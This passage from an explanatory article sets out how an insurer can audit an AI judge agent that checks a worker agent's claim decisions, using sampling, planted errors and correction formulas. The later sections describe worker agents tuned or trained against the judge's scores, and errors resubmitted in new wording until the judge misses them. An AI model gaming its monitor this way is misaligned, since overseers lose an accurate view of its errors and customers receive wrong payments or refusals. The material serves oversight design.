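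Tracking how often handlers override the judge is inexpensive, but the override rate is hard to interpret. If handlers override 1% of verdicts, the judge may be excellent or the handlers may not be reading them. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that nobody can tell whether a person relied on the AI when the two agreed from the start. An insurer that records the handler's first decision can at least identify the disagreements. It can then calculate two rates used in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026): how often people who started out wrong accepted correct advice, and how often people who started out right kept their answer despite wrong advice. Both rates require an independent check of which answer was right.

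Results from the first month may not last. A 2018 study by Stevenson, cited in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, found that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back towards their old habits.

Having reviewers decide before they see the judge agent's verdict seems best for refusals and large payments, where the extra time matters little compared with a mistake. For small payments, showing the evidence clearly on the screen and occasionally planting errors would be more practical.

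### When a person makes the result worse

Suppose handlers sign off all 9,200 claims that the judge passed. They correct 70% of the 80 wrong decisions and wrongly change 1% of the 9,120 correct ones, so they fix 56 errors and create about 91. At $40 each, the reviews cost the insurer $368,000. Review reduces the number of errors only if handlers wrongly change fewer than about 0.6% of the correct decisions. It could still be worthwhile if they fix large errors and create small ones, but there is no guarantee that they will.

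The experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis support this concern. Clark (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, describes a task in which AI alone identified fake reviews with 73% accuracy. People were less accurate, and giving them the final decision led to worse results than leaving it to the AI.

Automation also makes simple decisions more consistent. Two handlers might treat the same $250 claim for spoiled food differently, and one handler might be stricter on some days than others, but a program subtracts the deductible the same way every time. Alan Muney, who helped develop PxDx, told ProPublica that manual review of every refusal would be an "administrative hassle" and add to the cost of medicine. He has a point about cost, especially for decisions that depend only on facts in the records.

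Recognising those decisions is difficult. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health programmes, use a system that automatically blocks payment for wrongly coded claims but doesn't refuse payment on medical grounds. Whether van Terheyden needed his blood test depended on the pain in his bones, although comparing the test with a list of diagnoses may look as simple as checking a code.

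## How can an insurer measure what its judge misses?

An insurer can't calculate its judge agent's catch rate if people review only the cases that the judge flags. In the batch of 10,000 claims, reviewers read the 800 flagged claims and find 320 errors. Nobody reads the other 9,200, so the insurer doesn't know how many errors they contain. The catch rate is 100% if they contain none and 50% if they contain another 320.

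Statisticians call this verification bias. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) points out that it arises when a model's confidence determines which of its outputs people check. Precision isn't affected, because the flagged claims alone are enough to show that 40% of flags are correct. An insurer could therefore report precision accurately for years without learning anything about what its judge misses.

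### Auditing the claims that passed

The remedy is to pick passed claims at random and have experts decide each one from the original documents, without seeing the judge's verdict. If an audit of *n* passed claims finds *m* errors, then

catch rate ≈ 320 / (320 + 9,200 × *m*/*n*).

If an audit of 300 passed claims finds no errors, the insurer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all passed claims are wrong, because at a 1% error rate a sample of 300 would be clean only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). That means at most 92 errors and a catch rate of at least 78%. The audit costs $12,000 at $40 per review.

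A clean sample doesn't mean there are no errors. The batch has 80 missed errors, so 300 audits would find two or three on average, but would find none about 7% of the time. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) found that partial checks are least informative when a large body of work contains only a few errors, as it does after a good judge has reviewed it.

Estimating the error rate takes many more audits than setting an upper limit. For a rate *r* and a margin of error *d*, the insurer needs about

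*n* = 1.96² × *r*(1 − *r*) / *d*².

With *r* at 0.87% (80 of 9,200) and *d* at 0.3 percentage points, *n* is about 3,700 claims, which cost $148,000 to audit. Even then, the catch rate could be anywhere from 75% to 86%. An insurer with 10,000 claims a month could spread the work over a year by auditing about 310 a month, as long as the judge and the claims don't change much in that time.

The insurer can audit fewer claims by sampling doubtful ones more heavily. Suppose 1,200 of the passed claims have low confidence scores and a 4% error rate, while the other 8,000 have high scores and a 0.4% error rate. About 2,800 audits then give the same precision, with 880 from the first group and 1,900 from the second. The insurer has to weight each group's result by the group's size, or the doubtful claims will inflate the estimate. The confidence scores only have to separate groups with different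 error rates. Choi and colleagues note that the scores don't have to be accurate for this.

An insurer that doesn't know those rates can run a small pilot first. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes a pilot audit of labels an AI model had given to LinkedIn records. Misses distorted the results far more than false positives did, so the next round of audits examined records the model had not flagged.

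When errors are this rare, auditors' mistakes can badly distort the measured error rate. If auditors catch 70% of the errors they review and wrongly mark 1% of correct decisions as errors, a true error rate of 0.87% will be measured as 1.6%, and most of the reported errors will be false. A second expert should therefore confirm each reported error.

### Test sets with expert answers

An insurer also needs to test a judge before the judge handles live claims. It can collect past drafts, have experts decide each claim, and compare the judge's verdicts with the experts' decisions.

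The number of wrong drafts in the test set matters more than its total size. With 50 wrong drafts, a measured catch rate of 80% has a margin of about 11 points either way. Narrowing the margin to 5 points takes about 250 wrong drafts, and if 4% of drafts are wrong, the insurer would have to label more than 6,000 claims to find that many.

Labelling individual findings gives more data per file. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) reports an evaluation of about 7,000 model checks from only 200 applications that counted missed errors separately from false alerts. However, errors within the same file may be correlated, so 7,000 findings from 200 files provide less information than 7,000 from different files.

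A judge tested only on errors that people corrected in the past will probably look better than it is. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI used programming errors of this kind in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, and noted that they are typically easier to spot because a person has already caught them once.

Experts' mistakes and disagreements also limit what a test set can show. Suppose experts wrongly mark 2% of correct drafts as errors. In a test set like the batch of 10,000, this adds 192 false errors to the 400 real ones. A judge that catches 80% of the real errors would then appear to catch only 56%.

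UNDERWRITE compared its judge with a single annotator on 100 conversations. An insurer can instead have two experts decide each claim separately and a third settle any differences. If the experts still can't agree, the claim may have no single right answer, and the judge should probably escalate it.

### Planting errors

An insurer can test its judge by planting errors. It takes a draft that experts agree is correct, changes one thing, and checks whether the judge flags the error. This gives the insurer as many wrong drafts as it needs, with little doubt about what is wrong in each. The insurer should also run the judge on the unchanged draft, as Mohammadi did with the simulated support desk.

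Ghafouri (2026) used this method in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* to test judges of AI agents that work with electronic health records. The study planted 416 faults in copies of correct runs and gave both versions to six open models to judge. The table shows how many faults the judges caught on average when they saw the whole run, and how many a rule-based program caught. The insurance examples are approximate.

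| Planted fault | Similar fault in insurance | Judges | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | Amount in the wrong currency | 99% | 30% |
| Wrong patient | Another customer's policy record | 98% | 100% |
| Wrong clinical code | Wrong code for the type of loss | 95% | 0% |
| Required test result never looked up | No search for earlier claims | 95% | 100% |
| Dose wrong by a factor of ten | Misplaced decimal point in a payment | 93% | 100% |
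| Action reported but not taken | Letter confirms a payment that nobody made | 80% | 100% |
| Test result ignored | Plumber's report ignored | 78% | 100% |
| Value misreported | $8,400 invoice read as $4,800 | 49% | 70% |
| All faults | | 84% | 71% |

Together, the program and a majority vote of the judges caught 97% of the faults, because they missed different ones. But Ghafouri used only runs that the program had already passed, so the test can't measure the program's false alarm rate.

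The judges did worst on misreported values, the kind of error in the burst-pipe draft. In 9 of 40 approvals that Ghafouri examined, the judge acknowledged in its explanation that a value contradicted the record but approved the run anyway. Such a contradiction would be harder to ignore if the judge had to label each statement and program code combined the labels.

Faults precise enough to plant automatically may also be easier to detect automatically. In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), a rule-based checker caught all 553 planted faults, while two model judges caught about 60%. Real errors may not match the rules as closely.

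Real errors may also be harder for a judge to catch than planted ones. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) compared programming mistakes written by models with those made by students. People mistook 84% of the model-written submissions for human work, but these submissions mostly contained a single, textbook-style mistake, while the students' errors were messier. An insurer might plant an error in a claim file by changing one digit, while a real error might come from a bad scan and a vague phone note.

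A designer may also fail to think of some kinds of error to plant. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, audited a system that answers questions about databases and withholds answers with a low confidence score. Its designers built the score to catch a list of expected failures. On 1,534 test questions, the score separated right answers from wrong ones only weakly, and the system withheld 35.7% of the correct answers. In one illustrative example, a query runs without an error and its arithmetic is correct, but it finds only two sites in a state that hold a chemical when the true number is 213. It misses the rest because the organisation stopped filling in the location column years ago.

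A designer can make planted errors harder to catch than real ones. McAleese and colleagues had programmers insert subtle bugs and confirm that an AI critic missed each one at least once in three attempts. A test like this is good for comparing judges, but it would underestimate their catch rate on ordinary errors.

The mix of planted errors also affects the measured catch rate. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test that planted 100 errors, spread evenly across categories, in ten research papers. All the AI reviewers struggled with omissions, and all of them missed the same seven errors. Suppose a judge catches 95% of misread figures and 50% of omissions. A test with equal numbers of each gives a catch rate of 72.5%, but if four-fifths of real errors are omissions, the true rate is 59%. Random audits can show the real mix, and the errors they find are good models for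 the next planted set.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

The share of drafts that a judge flags is not the worker's error rate, because the judge misses some errors and flags some correct drafts. If *q* is the share it flags, then *q* = *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*, with *e*, *c* and *f* again the error rate, catch rate and false alarm rate. Solving for *e* gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, published in 1978:

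*e* = (*q* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*).

In the batch, the estimated error rate is (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 4%. If the judge flags 11% of drafts the next month, the estimate rises to 8%, so an increase in flags from 8% to 11% can mean that the error rate has doubled.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to model judges and adds a confidence interval that reflects the uncertainty about *c* and *f*. This uncertainty matters a great deal when errors are rare. If the true false alarm rate were 6% instead of 5%, the batch's estimate would fall from 4% to 2.7%. The formula can't replace the audit because it requires the catch rate as an input.

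A newer method, prediction-powered inference, combines a small random sample of expert labels with the judge's verdicts on all the other claims. In the tuned version,

estimate = expert error rate in the sample + *λ* × (flag rate elsewhere − flag rate in the sample).

The weight *λ* is larger when the judge's verdicts better predict the experts'. Suppose experts find errors in 4.2% of 500 sampled claims, and the judge flags 7.6% of the sample but 8% of the rest. The sample seems to contain slightly too few doubtful claims. For this judge the best weight is about 0.37, which raises the estimated error rate to 4.3%.

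*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods. The margins below are for the hypothetical batch. The first and last rows use ordinary sampling formulas, and the other rows use the paper's formulas.

| Method, with 500 claims labelled by experts | Margin around the true error rate of 4% |
|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | ±1.7 points |
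| Rogan–Gladen | ±2.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, untuned | ±2.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | ±1.5 points |
| Review of all 800 flags, plus 500 passed claims | ±0.7 points |

The last method takes 1,300 reviews, but an insurer that sends every flag to a person already does 800 of them. For that insurer, auditing passed claims is simpler and more precise than any correction formula. The formulas are more useful when the judge returns drafts to the worker and nobody checks its flags.

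Choi and colleagues also found that correcting for a judge's mistakes rarely reduces the number of human labels needed. They tested 56 pairings of a model with a judge on multiple-choice questions. Even under favourable assumptions, the correction needed fewer labels than a direct audit in only six pairings. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but correcting for its mistakes would have taken about four times as many labels as auditing the answers directly.

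Old labels can make a correction misleading. Lee and colleagues show that if only the worker's error rate changes, Rogan–Gladen still works but prediction-powered inference becomes biased. If the judge's own rates change, Rogan–Gladen fails too. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that one judge's *c* − *f* on biology questions was 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B. In this study, applying the same correction to both models could rank the worse one higher with high confidence. An insurer therefore needs fresh labels when it changes its worker agent.

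### What changes after launch?

An insurer can monitor the flag rate at no extra cost, but can't tell from the rate alone why it changed. If it falls from 8% to 7%, the worker's error rate may have dropped from 4% to 2.7%, or the judge's catch rate may have dropped from 80% to 55%. The insurer can find out which happened by auditing passed claims.

When the insurer or a supplier changes the judge's model or instructions, the insurer should rerun its test set before the new version handles live claims. A change in policy wording takes more work, because some of the expert answers may no longer be correct. Experts have to decide the affected claims again before the insurer can rely on the test.

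Old test claims also can't show how the judge will handle an unusual winter or a major storm. If storm claims make up 5% of a yearly audit of 3,700, the audit includes only 185 of them. Even if the judge handled all 185 correctly, its error rate for storm claims could be as high as 1.6%. The insurer needs a separate sample of storm claims, preferably from the first few weeks, when it can still correct the process.

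Worker agents may also adapt to the judge. Engineers might adjust a worker's instructions until the judge returns fewer drafts, and some developers train models directly on a judge's scores. Ghafouri cites the clinical agent Doctor-R1 as an example of such training. These changes mostly remove the errors that the judge catches and leave the ones it misses. The programmers in the OpenAI study produced a similar effect on purpose by selecting bugs that the critic sometimes missed. The selected bugs were noticeably harder to find, for the researchers as well as for the critic.

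Retries can have the same effect within a single claim. If a judge has an independent 20% chance of missing an error on each reading, and the worker keeps resubmitting the same error in different words, the error gets through 36% of the time with one retry and 49% with two. Limiting retries is safer, and so is keeping some audited claims away from the engineers who tune the worker.

Official guidance still gives little detail on methods. The International Actuarial Association's *Testing of Artificial Intelligence Models or Systems* (2025) has sections on continuous testing, monitoring, retraining and new model versions. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American standards agency NIST, describes gaps and open questions in monitoring and quotes practitioners' repeated calls for guidance on how to do it.

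### Appeals, complaints and reopened claims

Appeals, complaints and reopened claims reveal some of the errors a judge missed. They arrive late and mostly concern errors that hurt the customer, since people who are overpaid have little reason to complain. Many customers never appeal, and dashboards like Allianz's also don't show errors that nobody corrects.

Late evidence can still put an upper limit on the catch rate. If 25 of the 9,200 passed claims later prove wrong, the catch rate can't be above 93% (320 of 345). A clean audit of 300 claims puts the lower limit at 78%.

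The insurer should count each error under the month of the decision, not the month of the complaint. Otherwise a faulty update in March may look harmless until complaints arrive in September, when people may blame whichever version is then running. The insurer should also review reopened claims before counting them as errors, because a builder may have found hidden damage after a decision that was right on the evidence available.

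### Do some customers get more of the errors?

The error rate for a small group of claims can be much higher than the overall rate, and an audit can miss it. Suppose 500 of the passed claims include documents in a foreign language, and the decisions on only 15 of them (3%) are wrong. A random audit of 300 passed claims would include about 16 from this group, probably with no errors among them.

The insurer therefore has to sample such groups separately. If it audits 300 cases from a group and finds no errors, that group's error rate is likely below about 1%. Comparing groups takes far more audits. The insurer needs about 2,600 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 0.9% and 1.8%.

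Planting errors is a cheaper way to check whether the judge treats customers unequally. The insurer can put the same error into two files that differ only in language or the customer's name. It should compare false alarms as well as misses, because customers whose correct claims the judge flags more often will wait longer for their money. It should also compare wrongful refusals separately from overpayments, since two groups can have the same overall error rate even if one gets most of the overpayments and the other most of the refusals.

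### Figures an insurer could publish

American regulators now ask insurers who intervenes when a system's performance gets worse and what happened after a change of system or vendor, according to PYMNTS. The NAIC's pilot tool for examining insurers' AI has sections on the amount of AI in use, governance, high-risk systems and data. Fenwick's *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States* lists trials from March to September 2026 and expected adoption in November. In comments the NAIC published, one industry association asked regulators to drop the data section, calling it "overly burdensome".

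Regulators and customers would learn more about a judge from a short set of figures than from a long description of its design. The example below covers a year in which every month resembles the batch of 10,000 claims. The figures in the last four rows are invented.

| What to publish | Example |
|---|---|
| Decisions the judge reviewed, and the share it passed | 120,000, of which 92% passed |
| Size and method of the audit | 3,700 passed decisions, chosen at random |
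| Error rate among passed decisions | 0.87%, with a margin of 0.3 points |
| Catch rate | 80%, with a range of 75% to 86% |
| False alarm rate and precision | 5% and 40% |
| Wrongful refusals in a separate audit of passed refusals | 6 of 400, or 1.5%, with a range of 0.6% to 3.2% |
| Agreement between auditors who worked separately | 97% |
| Passed decisions overturned within 12 months | 300 |
| Changes to the judge, worker or policy wording during the year | New judge model in March, new wording in June |

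The insurer should also publish the error rate and catch rate for its main types of claim and for any customer group whose results differ noticeably. Each rate needs a range, because a judge that caught 8 of 10 known errors has a measured catch rate of 80%, but its true rate could be anywhere from 44% to 97%.
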